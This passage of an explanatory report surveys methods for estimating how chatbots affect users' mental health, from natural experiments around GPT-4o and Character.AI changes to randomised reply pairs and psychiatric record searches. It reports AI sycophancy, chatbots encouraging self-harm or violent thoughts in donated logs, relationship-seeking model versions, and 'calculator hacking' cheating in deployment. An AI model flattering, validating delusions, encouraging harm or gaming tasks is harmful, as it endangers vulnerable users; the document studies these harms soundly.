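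Dropout complicates the results further, because about 60% of the original participants had left the recruitment site, Prolific, and those with lower well-being and less intensive use were more likely to return. The difference in average life satisfaction between the first survey (4.99) and the second (4.41) isn't evidence of decline, because the second figure covers only the people who came back. The correction for dropout uses the number of tasks people had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted whether they returned and has no obvious connection with their well-being. That makes it better founded than the correction in the team's earlier survey.

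Zhang and colleagues recommend three or more surveys, or continuous records of use. In a stronger study, researchers would take daily use from the logs and send everyone a short weekly mood questionnaire outside the chatbot, even after they stopped using the chatbot. The researchers would then know whether mood or use changed first and could calculate weights for each week.

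## Which events in a model's deployment can serve as natural experiments?

Even frequent questionnaires can miss a confounder such as a break-up. A natural experiment can avoid this problem because the change in exposure comes from outside the people affected, as with a launch, an outage or an age limit. For example, when a company replaces its model, the timing doesn't depend on whether a particular user lost a job that week. But the company often replaces the model for everyone on the same day, and it may change several other things at once.

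### Launches that reach some places first

Suppose a companion app opens in Ireland in March but doesn't reach Denmark until the following year. Between February and August, young adults' average PHQ-9 score rises from 5.0 to 5.6 in Ireland and from 4.6 to 4.9 in Denmark. The method called difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (5.6 − 5.0) − (4.9 − 4.6) = 0.3 points

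The two countries can start at different levels. The key assumption is parallel trends: without the app, Irish scores would have risen by the same 0.3 points as Danish ones. Researchers can check whether scores in the two countries moved together in earlier years, although a recession that hit only Ireland in April would still bias the result. They can also check whether the size of the effect is believable. If 5% of young Irish adults tried the app, an average effect of 0.3 points implies 6 points per user, unless the app also affected people who never opened it.

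The closest precedent with a completed study is Facebook's arrival at American colleges. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to other colleges in stages, and at first people needed a college email address to join. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the opening dates with a national survey of students' health. It found that Facebook's arrival at a college raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which it estimated to be about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The estimate covers everyone at the college, including students who never joined but whose friends did. A trial that assigned a few individuals to use Facebook would have missed most of these indirect effects.

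Estimates from staggered launches can also be wrong when a harm grows over time. Suppose Facebook worsens mental health by 0.1 points in its first year at a college and by another 0.1 in its second. If analysts compare a college that gets Facebook in year two with one that got it in year one, both worsen by 0.1 during year two, so the estimated effect is zero. Analysts can avoid this by comparing each college only with colleges that don't have Facebook yet.

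Chatbot launches are rarely staggered enough to serve as natural experiments. OpenAI began introducing ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra safeguards, on 18 August 2026 and expected full availability in Australia on 8 September, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). Three weeks is very little time for a difference in depression to develop, especially as the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, covers the previous two weeks.

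### Character.AI's ban on under-18s

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, and it completed the change on 25 November, according to SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026). Adults kept their access. Researchers could therefore compare how the well-being of 16- and 17-year-old users changed after the ban with how it changed among 18- and 19-year-old users over the same months. This would estimate the effect of losing the chats, which may differ from the effect of never having started them.

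*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours of conversation a day before the ban, so exposure fell in steps. Some teenagers may have been upset from the day of the announcement, and others may have moved to a rival app or passed as adults. School exams and holidays could also affect 17-year-olds differently from 19-year-olds, many of whom have left school. Researchers could check for that by repeating the comparison for the autumn of 2024, when there was no ban.

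Character.AI's logs can't show what happened to the teenagers who lost access, because those teenagers stopped producing conversations. Health records would cover them, but unless the records are linked to the logs, they can only show changes among all teenagers. Suppose 5% of 16- and 17-year-olds used the chats, and losing access cut their yearly risk of a depressive episode from 10% to 8%. The risk for the whole age group would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, and a small difference in trends between the age groups being compared could easily hide that.

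### When users choose the starting date

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied difference-in-differences to people who started using Replika, a companion app. They searched a Reddit forum for phrases such as "my Replika" and identified 3,451 active users. They treated each person's first post or comment in a Replika forum as the start of exposure, and collected everything the person wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

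The researchers compared Replika users with three groups: people who posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films or cute animals but not about AI. They used each person's earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress in their posts to estimate how likely that person was to be a Replika user, then compared people with similar probabilities. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group. The largest remaining imbalance was 0.23 standard deviations, just under the researchers' limit of 0.25.

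The table shows, in percentage points, how much more the share of posts flagged by a classifier rose among Replika users than in each comparison group.

| Signs of | General chatbots | Voice assistants | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Anxiety | 0.68 | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.54 |

The results hold across very different comparison groups, so it is less likely that an odd choice of group produced them. Replika users also wrote more about other people, which Yuan and colleagues count as a possible benefit.

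However, the users decided when to start, so this is not strictly a natural experiment. The method removes stable differences between people, and the researchers report that they checked for parallel trends beforehand. But if someone joins Replika in the week their marriage ends, their earlier posts may look normal, and their later posts will sound lonelier whether or not Replika had any effect.

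The starting date is also doubtful. Somebody's first post in a Replika forum may come months after their first conversation with the app, and a complaint may prompt it. Replika removed erotic role-play without warning in February 2023, early in the period that the researchers searched. Some people may have first posted because the removal upset them. If so, the estimate mixes the harm of having a companion with the harm of losing one of its features.

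The classifiers measure language. They were trained to recognise posts from forums such as r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, with about 90% accuracy, but nobody compared their labels with diagnoses of these users. People can start to write about loneliness because they have found a sympathetic forum, even if they are no lonelier than before. By definition, nobody had written in a Replika forum before their starting date, so part of the increase could come from a new subject and a new audience. The study doesn't show that Replika made its users ill, but it gives good reason to follow them with proper questionnaires.

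### Updates and withdrawals

When a company updates a model for everyone, no unexposed group remains. An interrupted time series uses the past as the comparison instead. On a graph of daily outcomes, the analyst fits a line to the days before the update, extends it, and looks for a departure:

expected outcome on day t = a + b × t + c × after + d × days since the update

Here a is the starting level, b is the existing trend, and "after" is 0 before the day of the update and 1 from that day on. The effect is the sudden jump c and the change of slope d. The key assumption is that the old trend would have continued without the update. Analysts can test this by looking for jumps on dates when nothing happened and by tracking a similar group that the update didn't reach.

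The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a good candidate for a natural experiment because OpenAI soon reversed it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, then began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. If the update did harm, any harmful outcome that responds quickly should rise on Friday and fall after the rollback. Other causes, such as a holiday or a news story, are unlikely to follow the same timetable.

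Even so, the comparison would estimate the effect of the whole update, not of sycophancy alone, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory, recent data and user feedback. Users who heard about the flattery may have started testing the model for fun, which would change the conversations in the logs. The full exposure lasted only about three days, so the event provides little evidence about slow harms such as dependence.

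Three days could still be enough to detect a sudden harm if the data covered enough people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users at the time. Suppose ten in every million have a psychiatric emergency each day, or 15,000 over three days, and the update raised that by 5%. The 750 extra cases would be about six times the typical chance variation. A country with 1% of the users would have 7 or 8 extra cases on top of 150, too few to distinguish from chance. No published study appears to have isolated this update's effect. OpenAI could do better than comparing dates before and after the update, since it tested the update on a small number of users before launch, but it looked at whether they liked the model and how they used it, rather than at harm.

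The later withdrawals of GPT-4o may show what happens to people who lose a model they are attached to. OpenAI removed it when GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, then brought it back for paying users. Researchers could compare paying users who got GPT-4o back with free users who had relied on it just as much. The comparison would be weak if people who pay for a chatbot are more attached to it, or if some free users started paying to get the model back.

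OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. If that share applied to all 900 million of ChatGPT's weekly users, 900,000 people would be affected. OpenAI could compare people who lost GPT-4o with people who used GPT-5.2 in similar ways and kept it. But the retirement fell on the day before Valentine's Day, a bad time to measure loneliness in people who may have considered the model a partner. OpenAI also retired several other models that day, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that GPT-5.1 followed on 11 March, so any lasting effect would soon overlap with the effects of another withdrawal.

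Researchers outside the company have mostly studied these events through public posts. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used an interrupted time series to track the tone and topics of a forum for people with AI partners around the launch of GPT-5. The 41,867 posts and comments it analyzed came partly from Reddit's lists of the newest and the most popular posts. Older posts were therefore more likely to be included if they had been popular, while recent ones could be included just for being new. This difference alone could change the average tone over time.

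*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) covers only 150 posts from the first 48 hours after the change. It argues that a longer study would have combined reactions to different models, because OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5 without saying so.

Do and colleagues pooled 19 platform changes from a list of 30 that includes the Character.AI ban and the withdrawal of GPT-4o. They analysed 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. To allow for wider shifts in mood, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Alexa. After an average change, the odds that a post showed signs of anxiety rose by 10.1%, of stress by 5.8% and of suicidal thoughts by 11.5%, though the 95% interval for suicidal thoughts includes zero. If 2% of posts had shown signs of suicidal thoughts before a change, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%.

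The rise in suicidal language was considerably larger when a change cut off or restricted something that users relied on for the relationship, such as a particular model. This fits the idea that losing a companion is distressing. But unless a change removed access altogether, the researchers included it only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly, so the sample leaves out changes that nobody minded. People may also have come to the forums to complain, which could make the average post more distressed without any individual feeling worse. And a classifier that looks for words and short phrases can easily misclassify grief over a chatbot as a wish to die.

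A gradual change is harder to attribute to an event than a sudden one. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about getting emotional support from ChatGPT or feeling attached to it began to increase in May 2024, shortly after the release of GPT-4o. The new model may have encouraged such use, but the number and kinds of people using ChatGPT were also changing. Those changes could also explain any cluster of psychosis cases that appeared in health records after the release.

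### An age limit with a blurred edge

People who turn 18 this month are very similar to people who will turn 18 next month. If a rule changes at 18, comparing the two groups comes close to a randomised trial. In this method, called regression discontinuity, the analyst plots an outcome such as depression scores by age, fits one line to people under 18 and another to people over 18, and measures the gap between the lines at 18. The key assumption is that nothing else that affects the outcome changes abruptly at that age.

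ChatGPT for Teens doesn't have a clean age cut-off, because OpenAI's software estimates users' ages and can make mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that the estimate is based on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the person is active and how they use ChatGPT. OpenAI applies the teenage safeguards when in doubt, and adults can remove them by confirming their age with a selfie. Some 19-year-olds will therefore have the safeguards and some 17-year-olds won't.

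A "fuzzy" regression discontinuity corrects for this by dividing the gap in outcomes by the gap in exposure:

effect = (outcome just under 18 − outcome just over 18) / (share in teen version just under 18 − share just over 18)

Suppose the average depression score is 5.8 among users just under 18 and 6.0 among those just over it, and that 85% of the younger group but only 15% of the older group have the teenage version. The estimated effect of the teenage version is −0.2 / 0.7, or about −0.29 points. This estimate applies only to people near 18 whose version depends on whether they have turned 18, so it doesn't measure the effect on 13-year-olds.

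Researchers would need users' true ages from a source other than the chatbot, because users can lie about their age. A surplus of users who claim to be just over 18 would suggest that some are lying. Turning 18 can also bring access to adult health services, gambling and other restricted apps. To check whether these changes matter, researchers could look for the same gap among people who don't use ChatGPT. Slow effects would be hard to see, since someone who turned 18 a month ago may have spent years with a teenager's settings.

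OpenAI could use its software's age estimate as a second cut-off. If the teenage version switches on when the estimated probability of being under 18 passes 50%, for example, users at 51% and 49% should be much alike in age and habits. Users don't know their own scores, so they can't easily place themselves just above or below the line. The analysis should group people by their first score, not by whether they later sent a selfie. Anyone outside OpenAI would need the scores to do this.

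Comparing teenagers before and after the August launch would be less convincing. The launch coincided with the return to school in many countries, and TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that a court in New Mexico ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram that month. The comparison would also estimate only the effect of what OpenAI added in August, because the company had been using age prediction since January 2026 to limit sexual role-play and depictions of self-harm, among other things. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the August additions included homework reminders, scheduled study hours and parental notifications about eating disorders. It is early for results, as SmarterArticles reports that applicants for OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers and AI were to hear back only by 13 November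 2026.

### Outages

An outage stops people from using a chatbot regardless of how they feel that day. Researchers can treat it as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the exposure but has no other connection with the outcome. The simplest estimate divides one difference by another:

effect of use = difference in outcome / difference in use

Suppose a companion app fails one evening in half of a country's regions. Users there spend 10 minutes on it instead of the usual 30, and the next morning they rate their loneliness 0.1 points lower on a ten-point scale than users elsewhere. The estimated effect of the app is an increase in loneliness of 0.1 / 20 = 0.005 points per minute of use, or 0.15 points for half an hour.

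The calculation assumes that the outage affects loneliness only by reducing use of the app. This would be false if people were upset about being cut off, or if the same failure took down their messaging apps. The outage also has to be unrelated to users' moods, which is doubtful if servers tend to fail when demand is unusually high. Two comparisons can partly check these assumptions. People in the affected regions who never use the app should be about as lonely as similar people elsewhere, and users in affected and unaffected regions should have given similar answers the day before the outage.

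An outage is best suited to studying outcomes that can change within hours, such as sleep that night or calls to a crisis line. Researchers can't use it to measure the effects of a year of companionship. Logs of failed attempts to connect could identify the people who wanted to talk during the outage. Researchers could compare them with people who connected successfully at the same hour a week earlier, counting only each person's first attempt because lonelier people may keep trying.

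### Different tasks, same version

Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, looks for a comparison that survives a global launch. Tribbia, who works at Google, points out that a new version may improve much more at coding than at creative writing. Programmers and novelists then experience different improvements although they use the same model in the same week, with the same publicity around it. For each user, the method calculates

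experienced quality = sum over tasks of (share of past use on the task × the version's quality at the task)

It then compares users of the same version with one another. The shares come from before the new version arrived, so they can't be a response to it.

Tribbia tested the method on 100,000 artificial users over 26 weeks, with a built-in effect of quality on how often they were active. The method recovered 81 to 88% of that effect, while a simpler analysis that ignored versions recovered 63%. The method fell short because past use predicts later use imperfectly. A correction raised the estimate to 102% of the true effect, but it also raised the estimate for session length from 99% to about 115%.

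These results show that the calculation works when its main assumption holds, because the artificial data were built to satisfy it. The assumption is that, after adjusting for the version and users' earlier characteristics, the mix of tasks is unrelated to anything else that changes the outcome. That seems unlikely for harms. Suppose a new version is 2 points more sycophantic in personal conversations and no different in coding. Someone who spends 80% of their time on personal conversations gets 1.6 points more sycophancy, and someone who spends 10% gets 0.2. If the first group's depression scores then rise by 0.7 points more than the second's, the estimated effect of each point of sycophancy is a 0.5-point rise in depression scores (0.7 / 1.4). But people who confide in a chatbot may be going through a divorce or an illness, and their scores could have risen by 0.7 points more even without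 the new version.

Fixing the shares in advance also misclassifies people who used ChatGPT for spreadsheets in March and began confiding in it in May. They would count as barely exposed, though they may be among those most at risk.

One of Tribbia's checks could expose diverging trends by testing whether the quality of the next version "predicts" outcomes before that version exists, which it shouldn't. The check was uninformative in the artificial data because every task improved with every version, so users' current and future exposures were almost identical. It could be more informative for sycophancy, which has gone down as well as up. If outcomes for people who mostly had personal conversations were already worsening relative to programmers' before the April 2025 update, or kept worsening at the same rate after the rollback, their circumstances would explain the decline better than the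 model would.

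## Can the randomness in a model's replies show what its behaviour does to people?

A new version changes everyone's replies at once, but two people using the same version can also get different replies by chance. At each step in writing a reply, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word and draws one at random using those probabilities. The same message could therefore get a flattering answer once and a frank answer the next time. Replies can differ in substance as well as wording. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times each with the randomness setting at 1.0. Depending on the model, 13–24% of the requests got a mixture of refusals, partial help and full help.

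Ordinary comparisons of replies are badly confounded, because what people write affects the reply they get. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot wrote it. Romantic replies may keep people talking, but people who want a romance also prompt such replies and might have kept talking anyway.

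In July 2026, researchers proposed a method that treats each reply as an experiment on one person. The logs must include at least one reply the user could have received but didn't, which makes the record a "logged counterfactual exposure". They must also include the probability that the user would receive that reply instead of the one they saw.

### An experiment on one person

Suppose a company wants to know whether a flattering reply makes people more likely to return the next day. For each message, the model generates two replies in the same way. The user sees the first, and the company stores the second as a spare. Half of the 20,000 users are lonely, which the company doesn't know. Lonely users' messages get a flattering reply 80% of the time, compared with 20% for other users' messages. After a frank reply, 70% of lonely users return the next day, compared with 30% of the others. A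 flattering reply raises both return rates by 5 percentage points.

| Reply the user saw | Spare reply | Lonely users | Other users | Returned next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Flattering | 6,400 | 400 | 72.6% |
| Flattering | Frank | 1,600 | 1,600 | 55.0% |
| Frank | Flattering | 1,600 | 1,600 | 50.0% |
| Frank | Frank | 400 | 6,400 | 32.4% |

If the company ignores the spares, it finds that 67% of people return after a flattering reply and 38% after a frank one. Almost all of that 29-point difference comes from loneliness. The method uses only the two middle rows, where the replies differ, and gets the right answer of 5 points:

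effect = average outcome (saw flattering, spare frank) − average outcome (saw frank, spare flattering)

This works because both replies start from the same conversation. If the model has a probability q of flattering a particular user, the chance of a flattering reply and a frank spare is q × (1 − q), and the chance of a frank reply and a flattering spare is (1 − q) × q. These are equal for every user, so the two middle rows contain the same mix of people, apart from chance differences. Loneliness, a recent divorce or a family history of psychosis can affect the reply only through the information the model receives, which is identical for both replies. Researchers therefore don't need to identify or measure these factors.

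The analysis has to exclude the rows with matching replies because they contain no comparison. Counting the 13,600 users in those rows as showing no effect would shrink the estimate from 5 points to 1.6 points.

Some systems write two candidates and then favour one of them, with some randomness. The company must then log the odds. If the unseen reply was k times as likely to be chosen as the one the user saw, the user's reply had a probability of p = 1 / (1 + k), and

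effect = average over mismatched pairs of (s × outcome / p)

where s is 1 if the user saw the flattering reply and −1 if they saw the frank one. An outcome that followed a reply with a one-in-four chance counts four times. When the odds are even, this gives the same answer as the simpler formula.

A company that stored no spares can estimate q by rerunning the same model on the old conversation. It can then use inverse probability weighting, with probabilities that come from the model itself. To calculate the weights, the researchers recommend resampling until the kind of reply the user saw has come up a fixed number of times, say five. If that takes 25 attempts, the weight is 25 / 5 = 5. Weights calculated this way are correct on average.

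In the example, weighting all 20,000 users gives return rates of 55% after flattery and 50% after frankness, as before. But applying these weights to mismatched pairs whose spares the model drew independently would bias the estimates, because those pairs are already balanced. The return rates would then be 43% after flattery and 62% after frankness, and the company would wrongly conclude that flattery drives people away.

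### Checks on the randomness

The spare reply is a good negative control, meaning an exposure known to have no effect, because nobody saw it. In the table, people who saw a frank reply returned 50% of the time if their spare was flattering and 32.4% of the time if it was frank. That gap can only reflect differences between the people, so the company shouldn't trust a comparison that ignores the spares.

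Researchers need to check that resampling reproduces the conditions in which the user got the original reply, including the model version, hidden instructions and randomness setting. If it does, and the estimated chance of flattery for a group of messages is 30%, about 30% of the original replies to those messages should be flattering.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) show in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a company can resample on a large scale but can get the conditions wrong. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. To predict how a new model would behave, they cut old conversations off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", a form of cheating, per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. The largest errors came mainly from differences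 between the resampling set-up and the live product, especially in the tools available to the model. The problem may be smaller for ordinary conversation without tools, but storing a spare reply at the time avoids it altogether.

The paper that introduced the method tests it algebraically on an invented lending website, where a model tailors its pitches to each lender. As the tailoring came to depend more on an unrecorded trait, a regression that adjusted for the recorded traits gave estimates further from the true value, while the comparison within pairs stayed correct. This confirms the method's logic, but the result follows from the assumption that the choice within each pair is random, so it can't show how well the method works in a live product. No published study appears to have used the method to measure a harm to chatbot users.

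### What "the effect of flattery" means here

The estimate is the combined effect of flattery and everything that accompanies it in the model's replies. Suppose the flattering reply in each pair is on average 50 words longer than the frank one, and an extra 50 words alone raises the share of users who return by 2 percentage points. Flattery itself then accounts for only 3 of the 5 points. An analyst could separate the two effects by looking at pairs that differ in flattery but have the same length, unless the model always changes both together. A company deciding whether to send the franker of two drafts needs only the combined effect, since the other features would change too.

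The estimate also mainly covers conversations in which the model was reasonably likely to give either a flattering or a frank reply. A message with even odds of flattery yields a mismatched pair half the time, compared with about 2% of the time for a message that gets flattery 99% of the time. Giving the rare frank replies heavy weight would make the estimate unstable, so the researchers recommend leaving out cases with extreme probabilities.

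A model's earlier replies influence its later ones. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Jinnan Li, 2026) demonstrated this by replaying users' messages while changing only what the model had previously written. After weeks of agreeing that a user's neighbours are spies, a model may agree almost every time. The chats that cause most concern would then contain hardly any randomness to use, which is a serious limitation for the study of delusions.

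### How this differs from off-policy evaluation

Companies have long used randomness in their systems to estimate how a different system would have performed. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) is an early example, from online advertising. This approach, called off-policy evaluation, requires a log of the probability of whatever the user saw. Each outcome then counts in proportion to how much more likely the new system would have been to show the same thing:

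value of the new system = average of (outcome × probability under new system / probability under old system)

This method works well when a website chooses among ten advertisements. A chatbot's 200-word reply, however, is practically unique, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its 200 words. If the new system made each word just 5% more likely, that reply would count more than 17,000 times (1.05²⁰⁰), and a few such replies could determine the result. The newer method avoids this by using only which of two kinds of reply the user happened to get. But it estimates the effect of one feature and doesn't predict how an entirely different system would perform.

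Neither method removes the confounding that arises when users choose their own model. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) prove in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that a small randomised experiment, combined with replays of the candidate models on stored conversations, is enough to compare models fairly. The ordinary logs then only make the estimate more precise. A company could also have two models answer each message and send the user one answer at random.

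### Many replies, one person

Harms are much harder to detect from single replies than a change in how often users return to a chatbot, which is not itself a harm. A company would have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point effect in the example with about 1,600 mismatched pairs in each direction. If one flattering reply instead raised the risk of a psychiatric emergency the next day from 10 to 11 in a million, the company would need about 165 million pairs in each direction for the same chance of detecting this, along with hospital records for the users.

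A harm that builds up could be studied using all of a person's replies, but chance tends to even out, so most people would get similar amounts of flattery. Among people who each get 100 replies with even odds of flattery, about 95% will receive between 40 and 60 flattering ones. A trial that assigned people to a flattering or a frank chatbot would compare 100 flattering replies with none. If every flattering reply had the same small effect, the trial would need only about a hundredth as many people as a study that relied on chance differences.

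The replies also affect one another. Researchers who test phone apps face a similar problem in micro-randomised trials, in which an app chooses at random, hundreds of times, whether to send the same person a prompt. They estimate an "excursion effect", the effect of departing once from the app's usual behaviour. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) notes that this effect depends on how often the app sends prompts in general. Similarly, a flattering reply may have a different effect if the chatbot is usually frank than if it has already paid the person fifty compliments. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, extends the idea to outcomes measured at the end of a study, which could include a depression score taken weeks later. The method still estimates the effect of one decision at a time, averaged over most of the others.

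Carry-over between turns can make a better model look worse. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Hannah Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which two models draft emails for 100 users each. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the new model's drafts are more often excellent. The new model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old model on 30%. Users who get an excellent draft try something difficult next, while those who get a merely usable one make another routine request.

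| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable drafts, first request | 90% | 90% |
| Routine second requests | 80 | 10 |
| Difficult second requests | 10 | 80 |
| Usable drafts, second request | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The new model is at least as good at both kinds of task, but its success rate is lower because people trusted it with harder ones. A count of distressed messages could mislead in the same way if a sympathetic reply encourages people to describe their troubles. Comparing mismatched pairs doesn't solve this, because the problem is in the outcome being measured. Researchers would still need a questionnaire outside the chat.

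Carry-over also makes estimates less precise. In a simplified model, Li multiplies how strongly replies affect users by how strongly users affect replies. If the product is 0.5, averages over long conversations have about four times the variance they would have if users didn't adapt. If it is 1 or more, the averages become less precise as conversations get longer, so researchers would need more people rather than longer conversations.

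Some effects take weeks to appear. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But in a separate study, 54.6% of 500 people chose the sycophantic chatbot when asked which of the three they would most like to continue talking to. A company that measured only whether users came back could easily count the sycophantic chatbot as a success and miss this harm.

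Researchers also cannot estimate the effect of sustained use by adding up the effects of single replies or conversations. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned people to versions of a model that either sought or avoided a personal relationship. In one trial, 2,028 people talked to their version every weekday for four weeks. By the end, the relationship-seeking versions had raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.83 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the relationship-avoiding versions. In a second trial, 1,506 people had just one conversation, and a month later the difference was 1.29 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Multiplying 1.29 by the 20 weekdays of the first trial would give about 26 points, more than four times the observed effect,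 and treating the effect of one conversation as zero would miss the effect of sustained use.

Other effects fade. People initially rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. An estimate based on first conversations would have overstated their long-term appeal.

The randomness in ordinary replies is best suited to studying quick reactions, such as whether someone ends a conversation, comes back the next day or follows a piece of advice. A company whose model already writes two drafts of each reply could study slower harms by changing how it chooses between them. For a month, it could always send a random half of its users the franker draft and the rest the more flattering one, then ask all of them, including those who had stopped using the chatbot, about their mood and friendships.

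## How can rare and severe harms be detected and tested?

A month-long trial comparing franker replies with more flattering ones can measure mood, but it would have to be enormous to include many suicide attempts or first episodes of psychosis. For rare events, researchers usually start with people who have already had one and look for signs that a chatbot was involved.

### Two searches of medical records

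In Denmark, a team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. Of more than ten million clinical notes, 181 notes about 126 patients mentioned a chatbot or ChatGPT. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Delusions were the main problem for eleven of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and an eating disorder for five. The team also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help, for instance for company or to understand their symptoms.

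Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says the 38 cases are only a small part of the total, but thinks growing awareness among staff explains part of the increase over time. The team says the study does not establish a causal link.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, carried out a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, they found 73 with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. Chatbot use appeared to have made the psychosis worse in 28 of them. Another 17 had used chatbots for ordinary things such as recipes, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

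Seventeen of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis" were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 ordinary users and 8 of the 28 patients with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. That is plausible, but clinicians take a fuller history from a new patient and are more likely to look for a trigger, so they may record more about chatbots in first episodes.

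The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18 patients and had set off psychosis in only three previously healthy people. One of the creators of this classification said in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that the second kind of case is "very hard to prove". A clinical note can't show whether the person would have fallen ill anyway, and 25 of the 28 patients had taken psychiatric medication before.

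Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that this model was known for sycophancy, but that their study can't establish causation. Growth in use could produce the same pattern. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. If the number of users grew steadily between these dates, from zero at launch to 900 million in early 2026, about 88% of all use during the study period came after GPT-4o's release. At a constant risk per user, we would expect about 25 of the 28 cases to come after the release, compared with the 24 that did.

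These are worldwide figures, and if people in Tennessee took up ChatGPT earlier than others, the expected number would be lower. Greater awareness among clinicians would raise it. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt began the study after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, and clinicians who have noticed a pattern are more likely to ask about it. So the clustering is very weak evidence that GPT-4o was more dangerous than earlier models, but it doesn't rule that out either.

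The count also seems to depend heavily on who looks for cases. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, which summarises a New York Times survey, mentions a Vanderbilt psychologist who in one year had seven patients whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. That is a quarter of the number the record search found across the whole centre in more than three years.

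Bergson and colleagues' prevalence of 0.013% (28 out of 215,712) is not comparable with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, although they say it "converges" with that estimate. Their Vanderbilt figure covers 40 months, and its denominator includes mental health patients who may never have used a chatbot. It also counts only patients whose notes linked a chatbot to worse psychosis, while OpenAI counted signs of illness whatever their cause. The Danish study's 38 patients out of 53,974 also come to 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence, because that figure covers nearly three years and includes eating disorders.

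### What donated chats add

Medical notes seldom record what the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* instead studies 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. Many came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. A language model labelled the messages, and two researchers checked every message it flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

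After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm about 10% of the time. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbots encouraged users who expressed violent thoughts, with 17% in one passage and a third in others. Either figure would indicate a serious fault, and a company can reasonably fix it without proof that it injured anyone.

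The chats can't show how much these replies contributed to the users' delusions, because the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, leaving no comparison group. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, but it was also ChatGPT's default model for over a year. To tell whether 81% is unusually high, we would need to know GPT-4o's share of conversations among similar heavy users who came to no harm.

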